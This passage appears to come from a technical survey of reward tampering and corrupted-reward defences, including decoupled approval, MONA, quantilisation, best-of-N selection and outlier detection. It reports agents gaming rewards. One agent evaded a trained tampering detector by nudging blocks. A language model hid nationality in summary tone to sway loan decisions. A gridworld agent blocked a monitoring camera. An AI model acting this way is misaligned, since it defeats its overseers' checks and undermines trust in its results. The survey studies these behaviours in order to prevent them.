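| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

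The last learner had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, which gives a rough estimate of how often blocks are disturbed by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate.

Much of the improvement came from approval itself, before any decoupling. An approval agent optimises one step at a time, so it has no reason to cross the room to reach a block. In the videos, it gathered apples until it happened to pass a block, threw the block, and went back to the apples. Decoupling removed the motive for the throw. With policy gradients, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%. The returns were 13.4 and 13.7, a difference that could be chance because returns varied by up to 1 between runs. Decoupling would matter more in a task where the agent often passed the blocks.

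Uesato and colleagues trained the tampering detector, a neural network, on labelled examples. It worked well on a standard agent that had not trained against it, flagging tampering in 98% of all episodes and missing none in which the agent tampered. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's output, and ended the episode whenever the detector's confidence that the agent was tampering exceeded 50%. The new agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

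Results for standard agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, so the rise from 78% to 84% does not show that the detector made tampering worse. It still shows that a detector's accuracy on one agent's behaviour is weak evidence of how well it will work once another agent trains against it. Decoupled approval did not rely on recognising tampering, because the ratings included no penalty for it.

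The ratings in this experiment came from a network trained on secure true rewards, so they were unusually accurate. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. The results support the claim that decoupling removes a motive to tamper, but they do not show that people could supply the ratings.

### Bonuses that favour one action

The bonus cancels only if it is the same whichever action the agent asks about. This assumption fails if pressing the button raises the user's opinion of button-pressing in particular. Uesato and colleagues call an action that raises its own rating "self-aggrandizing". They consider the assumption too strong for many real settings. Self-aggrandizing actions bring back the problem of a state that overstates its own reward.

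Suppose the bonus of 10 in the example above applies only when the agent both presses the button and asks about it. If the agent presses with probability p, the average rating is 10p for the button and 1 for work, so the button has the higher average only when p exceeds 0.1. Below that, training makes pressing rarer, so an agent that rarely presses the button at first would tend to stop. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why their method worked in the apple task, where moving a block does not shift every rating equally.

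A short circuit that replaces every rating with 1 also breaks the assumption, but does less harm. If the correct rating is 0.9 for work and 0 for the tampering action, work is still rated higher by an average of 0.9 × (1 − p). This gap shrinks as tampering becomes more common and disappears only if the agent always tampers. Decoupling can therefore help the robot in the shower if someone can rate its actions correctly and the fault affects all ratings alike.

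### Witnesses who make the same mistakes

A majority vote over states requires a limit on how many of them are wrong, but their errors need not be independent. Shared errors make such a limit hard to justify. Kohli (2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

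If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 questions all nine were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Even when the nine agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

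In Theorem 19's terms, a question that all nine judges get wrong has a q of at least 9. A majority vote would need at least ten correct witnesses to outnumber them, and adding models that make the same mistake would not supply any. Kohli found that cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still beat every individual judge, whereas Kohli found that the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. Using judges from different families gives somewhat better checks than using different prompts for the same model, but a source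 of evidence that fails for different reasons, such as a physical measurement or a check in a safe state, should add more.

### Approval that does not wait for the outcome

An approval agent plans no further than the current step, so the person rating it has to foresee where each action leads. Decoupling makes this harder, because the person must also judge actions the agent did not take, whose results nobody will see. Rating the outcome afterwards would be easier, but then an agent could earn approval by making the outcome look good.

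Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, examined this trade-off. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. Unlike in decoupled approval, the overseer rates the action that the agent actually takes. The protection comes from keeping the results of that action out of the rating, and from not passing later rewards back to earlier steps.

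Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the reward and approval for its current step. The MONA agent may still try to impress the overseer now, but it gains nothing by preparing a deception that would increase its reward only in later steps.

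They tested this in three settings, giving ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards in each:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. With MONA, its observed reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
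- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
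- In a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, the agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. An ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

In one version of the loan task, approval depended on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the approval for the summary was the reward this decision earned. The frozen copy was separate from the model in training, much like a witness in another state, but its decision depended on text that the model was learning to manipulate. The model again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to the tone and earned more reward.

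Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, which also restricts the agent most, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the final reward and calculates approval from it, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Between the two, an overseer might use a prediction market to estimate how well an action will turn out. Traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

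MONA does not help if the robot can get a false reward in a single step. If the shower is next to the kitchen, one move gives the robot a reading of 1, and only a strong enough rating against that move would deter it. The false reading gives the robot no reason to set out for a shower several rooms away, but it would give the robot a reason to stay if it got there.

MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer cannot understand in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Partly for this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

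Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one may also hurt performance. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original experiment's published data to confirm that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and MONA with perfect approval in none. Heath then trained agents on approval from a learned classifier. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, and mostly failed at everything, so its results are weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe or can work.

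### Keeping the evaluator apart from what it evaluates

Other researchers build the separation into the model of the environment. In a *monitored MDP*, the state has two parts, one for the environment and one for the monitor that passes on the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the supervisor would still give the same ones if present. An agent that accounts for this can learn an action's value while the supervisor is present and rely on that value after the supervisor leaves.

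This is a form of decoupled feedback, since the agent learns about a situation under one state of the monitor and applies the result under another. But the convergence guarantee in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) assumes, among other things, that the monitor reports either the true reward or nothing. The guarantee therefore covers missing rewards, such as when a broken sensor reports nothing, but not false ones like those from the sensor in the shower.

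Separation also removes only the errors that the link to reward causes. In the self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting, ignoring a model's grades for its own summaries reduced grade inflation by less than half.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) avoids reports where it can. It studies small neural networks that learn to care for a recipient in a finite simulated world, and it bases the training measure on the recipient's actual state, so a falsified report or a hidden observation earns the network nothing. One of its theorems gives the share of report-based signal the method can tolerate. The designers of a small simulation can read the recipient's state directly, but a language model would first have to work out from someone's words who needs help and what an action would do for them. The paper leaves open whether large models form a description of these things internally.

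## Using the reports more cautiously

Sometimes the agent has only the reward readings it collects itself, but the designer can still change how it uses them. *Quantilisation* makes the agent choose at random among states with high readings instead of going to the state with the highest one. Another method discards readings that don't fit those of similar states. Both use ordinary reward data, so by the No Free Lunch theorem each works only under some assumption about the false readings.

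### Choosing at random among high readings

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation in 2015. Everitt and colleagues adapted it to CRMDPs. Their agent has a threshold δ below 1 and follows three steps:

1. Walk at random until it has visited every state.
2. List the states with an observed reward of at least δ.
3. Pick one of these at random, each with equal probability, then go there and stay.

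In the house with 1,000 rooms and one broken sensor, a robot that chooses the room with the highest reading always ends up in the worthless room. If 50 rooms have readings of 0.9 or more, a quantilising robot with a threshold of 0.9 ends up there one time in 50.

Random choice helps because a maximising agent prefers exactly the states that overstate their reward. It would gain nothing if the false readings were in random places. Everitt and colleagues compare this with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few particular ones. If the list is shuffled first, no particular list is reliably slow to sort.

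### The regret bound

Suppose an easy environment has n states, none of them known to be safe, and at most q of them misreport. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let m be the number of states on the agent's list. At most q of them misreport, and in the worst case these are worth 0. The others have correct readings, so each is worth at least δ.
2. The agent picks a correctly reporting state with probability at least 1 − q/m. It therefore earns at least δ(1 − q/m) a step on average. No policy earns more than 1, so the regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/m).
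3. In an easy environment, at least (1 − δ)n states are worth δ or more, so the list has at least that many entries. Putting (1 − δ)n in place of m gives a regret of at most 1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).
4. Write p for q/n and x for 1 − δ. The guaranteed reward is then (1 − x)(1 − p/x), which equals 1 + p − x − p/x. This is largest when x = √p, where it equals (1 − √p)².

The best threshold is therefore δ = 1 − √(q/n), and the average regret is at most

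1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

Step 3 misses states that drop off the list because their reported rewards are too low. The bound still holds, because each such state accounts for one of the q faults.

A higher threshold raises the reward of the honest states on the list but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the false ones. The best compromise depends on the share of states that misreport:

| Misreporting states | Best threshold | Regret bound |
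|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 25 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 25 in 50 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

The last row is for the grid with the tampering switch. Picking a state at random gives a regret of at most about 0.5. Quantilisation guarantees lower regret than that only if fewer than about 8.6% of states misreport.

The improvement is large when faults are rare. In a house with 100 rooms and two broken sensors, the reward-maximising and evidence-weighing agents can both have a regret of 0.99, while the quantilising agent's regret is at most 0.26.

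### Results in the gridworld

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilising agents in the 25-tile grid where Q-learning had settled on the false tile. Only the good tiles, at 0.9, and the false one, at 1, read more than 0.1, so thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all produce the same list. An agent that draws evenly from this list should earn 0.9 times the share of good tiles on it. The table compares this with the average true reward over 100 runs:

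| Good tiles | Expected from an even draw | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

With four good tiles, the results match those expected from an even draw, within chance variation, but with one good tile they fall far below that level as the threshold rises. The gap between observed and true reward shows that these agents spent about 46%, 81% and 93% of their time on the false tile, compared with 50% for an even draw. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varied with the number of good tiles, but don't explain why.

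Even the worst of these agents earned more than Q-learning, which got 0.0085 with one good tile. But the rewards varied greatly between runs, because an agent that picks one tile and stays there does either well or very badly. Even with four good tiles, an agent that picks evenly at random between them and the false tile ends up on the false tile in a fifth of runs.

The grid also violates the bound's assumption that at most half of the tiles are worth less than 0.5. Even with four good tiles, 21 of the 25 are worth less than that. The threshold of 0.8 comes from the formula for one false state in 25, which limits regret to 0.36, but with one good tile, a perfectly even draw would have a regret of 0.45. The experiment therefore illustrates the method but doesn't test its guarantee.

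### When the agent has to keep moving

An agent that can't stay in one state, such as a cleaning robot that travels between rooms, has to choose among policies instead of states. The obvious approach is to pick at random from the policies with high observed reward.

This fails if many policies get their reward from the same place. Suppose a house has one shower that overstates its reward, and there are dozens of routes in and out of the shower. Each route is a different policy with a high observed reward, while policies that avoid the shower score less. A random draw would then mostly pick policies that visit the shower.

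Everitt and colleagues solve this by recording which states each policy gets its reward from. A state's contribution to a policy is the share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the state's reading. If a robot circles through four rooms, two reading 1 and two reading 0, each room that reads 1 contributes 1/4. A set of k states *supports* a policy at level δ if each of them contributes at least δ/k, so these two rooms support the policy at level 1/2.

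The agent then chooses sets that don't overlap, each supporting one policy, so that together they cover as many states as possible. It picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy that the state's set supports. The shower can now appear in only one set, however many routes lead to it. A policy supported by many states is more likely to be picked, which is good because it would take many false readings to spoil it.

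The regret bound is still 1 − δ(1 − q/m), as in step 2, but m is now the number of states in all the sets. This bound can be very weak. If the robot spends nine steps travelling for every step in a room with a reading of 1, δ can't exceed 0.1, so the bound is at least 0.9.

The agent is also impractical, because it has to estimate the value of every policy. With 25 tiles and five actions, there are 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies that always take the same action on the same tile. Everitt and colleagues offer the definition for theoretical purposes only.

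They do speculate about the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. A quantilising agent might therefore have to give up only about 20% of its observed reward to choose from a wide range of winning routes.

### Starting from trusted behaviour

Taylor's original version starts from a *base distribution* rather than a list of states. This could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A 0.1-quantiliser picks at random from the top 10% of this distribution, ranked by expected reward.

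The guarantee holds because keeping only the top tenth of actions makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If a person would do something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions, a quantiliser based on that person's behaviour does it at most once in 1,000. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantiliser is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution, however harm is measured.

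This protection weakens over a series of decisions. If the agent picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by applying the limit to the policy as a whole. It assumes that the reward function omits an unknown penalty that is small on average under the base behaviour. Its algorithm finds the best policy under this limit in polynomial time, without evaluating every policy. However, the designer has to supply the trusted base behaviour, which a CRMDP does not include.

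*Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten one. The pick is probably safe, but it is unclear where a trustworthy heap would come from.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies quantilisation to recorded human play. A q-quantiliser keeps the top fraction q of this play (q is not a number of states here). If the reward overstates the quality of the human play by at most k on average, and never understates it, then it overstates the quality of the quantiliser's behaviour by at most k/q on average. For example, if the average overstatement is 0.02 and the quantiliser keeps the top tenth, its true reward is on average at most 0.2 below its observed reward. The guarantee no longer holds if the reward can also understate quality without limit.

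Carey tested three tasks with deliberately poor rewards:

- A car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line, but its reward was how far right it was. An ordinary learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward was how far it leaned forward. The learner leaned over and fell.
- A pinball player's reward was the game score, but the designer didn't want it to trap the ball between two bumpers. The learner trapped the ball there.

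The quantilisers copied the human games that scored highest by the poor reward, and beat the ordinary learner in all three tasks. Keeping only the top 1% clearly helped the hopping robot compared with copying all the human games, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain copying in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. Carey's quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited number of games, so they only approximated the ones in the theorem.

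### Selecting less hard in language models

*Best-of-N* is a common way to improve a language model's answers. The model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so best-of-10 has the same limit as a 0.1-quantiliser. Unlike a quantiliser, it always takes the top score in its sample.

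Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets a false perfect score and no other answer scores as high. Best-of-10 returns such an answer about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% and best-of-1,000 about 63%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly found that, in models that control robots, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high as N grew.

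*Soft best-of-N* is closer to quantilisation. It picks an answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so the pick is random at λ = 0 and goes to the top-scoring answer when λ is very large. If nine answers score 0.8 and a false one scores 1, the false answer has a 23% chance of being picked at λ = 5, compared with 100% under ordinary best-of-N.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that for best-of-N and several related methods, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, one selection strength is best. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this strength but needs a sample of answers with known true rewards.

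Whether true reward eventually falls depends on how likely very large errors are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Whether or Where?* for scores equal to a bounded true reward plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a larger N keeps helping. If very large errors are rare but not negligible, the selected answer eventually becomes no better than a random one, because an extreme score then reflects the error more than the quality of the answer.

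They also checked 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. One reward model did best at N = 2, and the correctness of its selected answers fell by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. For three others, picking an answer at random worked better than selecting one by score.

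Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to choose a maximum N and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, this cap and a form of soft best-of-N each raised correctness by 9.2 points over best-of-32. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was less than one point for either method, because hard selection rarely caused problems in this data. A test with 32 answers is little guide to larger values of N, because it will usually miss a false answer that appears once in 10,000.

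*Satisficing* means accepting any option that is good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies it to secondary goals such as harmlessness, where an answer only has to score above a threshold. The method sets this threshold using another model's judgments or human feedback, so it too relies on some outside information.

### Finding readings that don't fit

Mancuso and colleagues try to identify the false readings themselves. They assume that the designer knows a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and that true rewards change smoothly over this distance:

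|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two readings differ by more than the distance between their states, at least one of them is false. A state's *total violation* adds up these excesses over all other states:

Σ max(0, |R̂(x) − R̂(y)| − d(x, y))

The paper prints "min" instead of "max". This must be a misprint, because "min" would ignore every violation and add up negative numbers for the pairs that obey the condition.

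One of their test grids has these readings, on a larger scale than the 0 to 1 of a CRMDP:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Row 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 5 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The agent starts at the bottom right, and the goal is at the top left. Both tiles that read 11 are really worth 6. The distance between two tiles is the number of moves between them.

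The false tile, at the top right, reads 11, while the tile to its left reads 7 and the tile below it reads 6. Each neighbour is one move away, so the differences of 4 and 5 exceed the distance by 4 − 1 = 3 and 5 − 1 = 4. Over the whole grid, the false tile's total violation is 17. The highest total for a correct tile is 4, which the tile below has only because it is next to the false one.

The algorithm sorts the tiles by total violation and works down the list:

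1. The two corner tiles come first, with 17 each. The algorithm marks the top right one as false because it disagrees with tiles that are still unmarked.
2. It marks the bottom left tile for the same reason.
3. The next tile no longer disagrees with any unmarked tile, so the algorithm stops.

The order matters because a correct state at the top of the list would be marked as false. Mancuso and colleagues therefore also assume that every false state violates the condition against the correct states by more than any correct state violates it against all states. They prove that, under these assumptions, the algorithm finds exactly the false states.

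The agent then replaces each false reading with the lowest reward consistent with smoothness. The top right tile must be worth at least 6 because one neighbour is worth 7, and at most 7 because the other is worth 6. The agent therefore uses 6, which happens to be correct. If some optimal policy avoids every false state, learning from these cautious values gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

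If a person can reveal the true reward of a few states, the gap between the lowest and highest possible values also shows which states would be most useful to ask about. Mancuso and colleagues suggest this as future work.

An agent that is still learning hasn't seen the whole grid, so a second version of the algorithm checks each trajectory separately. This version needs the stronger assumption that false tiles stand out within every trajectory. If the agent has seen only two neighbouring tiles, one reading 6 and the other 11, both have a violation of 4, and the algorithm can't determine which is false.

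Mancuso and colleagues tested the second version with PPO in this grid and in another with two more false tiles on the best route to the goal:

| Grid | Learner | True reward | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False corners | PPO on observed rewards | 48 | 5,421 |
| False corners | PPO on true rewards | 64 | 31,410 |
| False corners | PPO with the detector | 64 | 57,000 |
| False tiles on the route | PPO on observed rewards | 48 | 4,194 |
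| False tiles on the route | PPO on true rewards | 64 | 45,310 |
| False tiles on the route | PPO with the detector | 64 | 94,380 |

Without the detector, the learner went straight to a corner with a false reward. With it, PPO earned as much true reward as a learner trained on true rewards, but took 1.81 times as many episodes in one grid and 2.08 times as many in the other. Mancuso and colleagues warn that these counts are noisy. The result in the second grid is encouraging because the optimality theorem doesn't apply there, since no optimal policy avoids the tiles with false rewards. But both grids are tiny, and the researchers designed the false readings to stand out.

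*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a related idea for language models. Before best-of-N selection, the method lowers the scores of answers that differ from the model's typical ones, because the reward model is less reliable on them. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. The method would not catch a false score for an answer the model often gives.

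### When the overstatement is broad

Both methods depend on false readings being exceptional. Suppose eleven tiles in a row are all worth 6, but a fault makes them read

6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6

Nine of the readings are false, and the middle one is too high by 5. But neighbouring readings never differ by more than 1, so every total violation is zero and the detector marks nothing. The learner goes to the middle tile as if there were no detector.

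Quantilisation fails here too. With a threshold of 10, the list contains three tiles, all false. Correct tiles elsewhere could outnumber them only if enough also read 10 or more. If the row belonged to an environment with 100 states, nine false readings would raise the regret bound to 0.51, slightly worse than for choosing a state at random.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same weakness in a numerical example with a few possible outputs. The average true reward starts at 0.31. When the score overrates rare, poor outputs, stronger optimisation first raises true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it, so stopping early helps. When the score most overrates an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start. Staying close to the original behaviour gives little protection in that case, because the original behaviour already produces the overrated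 output often.

Developers often limit optimisation during training with a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward when a model's answers move away from those of the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that errors in the reward do more damage as this penalty gets weaker. It also proves that combining several reward models can reduce the damage, but that the problem persists if those models share errors.

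### When the distance measure is wrong

The detector also depends on the designer's choice of distance. If the designer halves all the correct distances in the grid above, many correct tiles appear to violate the smoothness condition. The goal tile, which is worth 10, then has a total violation of 16, more than any other correct tile. The algorithm marks it as false right after the two corners, which lowers the reward of the best tile in the grid.

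If the designer makes the distances five times too large, neighbouring readings can differ by up to 5 without being flagged. The reading of 11 next to a 6 is then acceptable, so the detector finds nothing.

Mistakes other than scaling are possible, because places that are close together may differ greatly in worth. In the robot's two-room house, the kitchen is worth 0.9 and the shower 0, so the smoothness condition holds only if the distance between them is at least 0.9. But the shower's false reading of 1 differs from the kitchen's by only 0.1. This makes the rewards look smoother than they are, so no correct choice of distance would expose the false reading.

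Mancuso and colleagues suggest learning the distance from the agent's experience. But if the agent used observed rewards to learn it, the false readings would also affect the distance that is supposed to reveal them.

Quantilisation depends on how the designer divides the world into states, even though it doesn't use a distance. If the kitchen is one state and the shower is ten, one for each place to stand, a robot that picks uniformly at random among the states with high readings will end up in the shower ten times out of eleven. If the designer treated the shower as a single state, this would fall to one time in two, with the same house and sensors.
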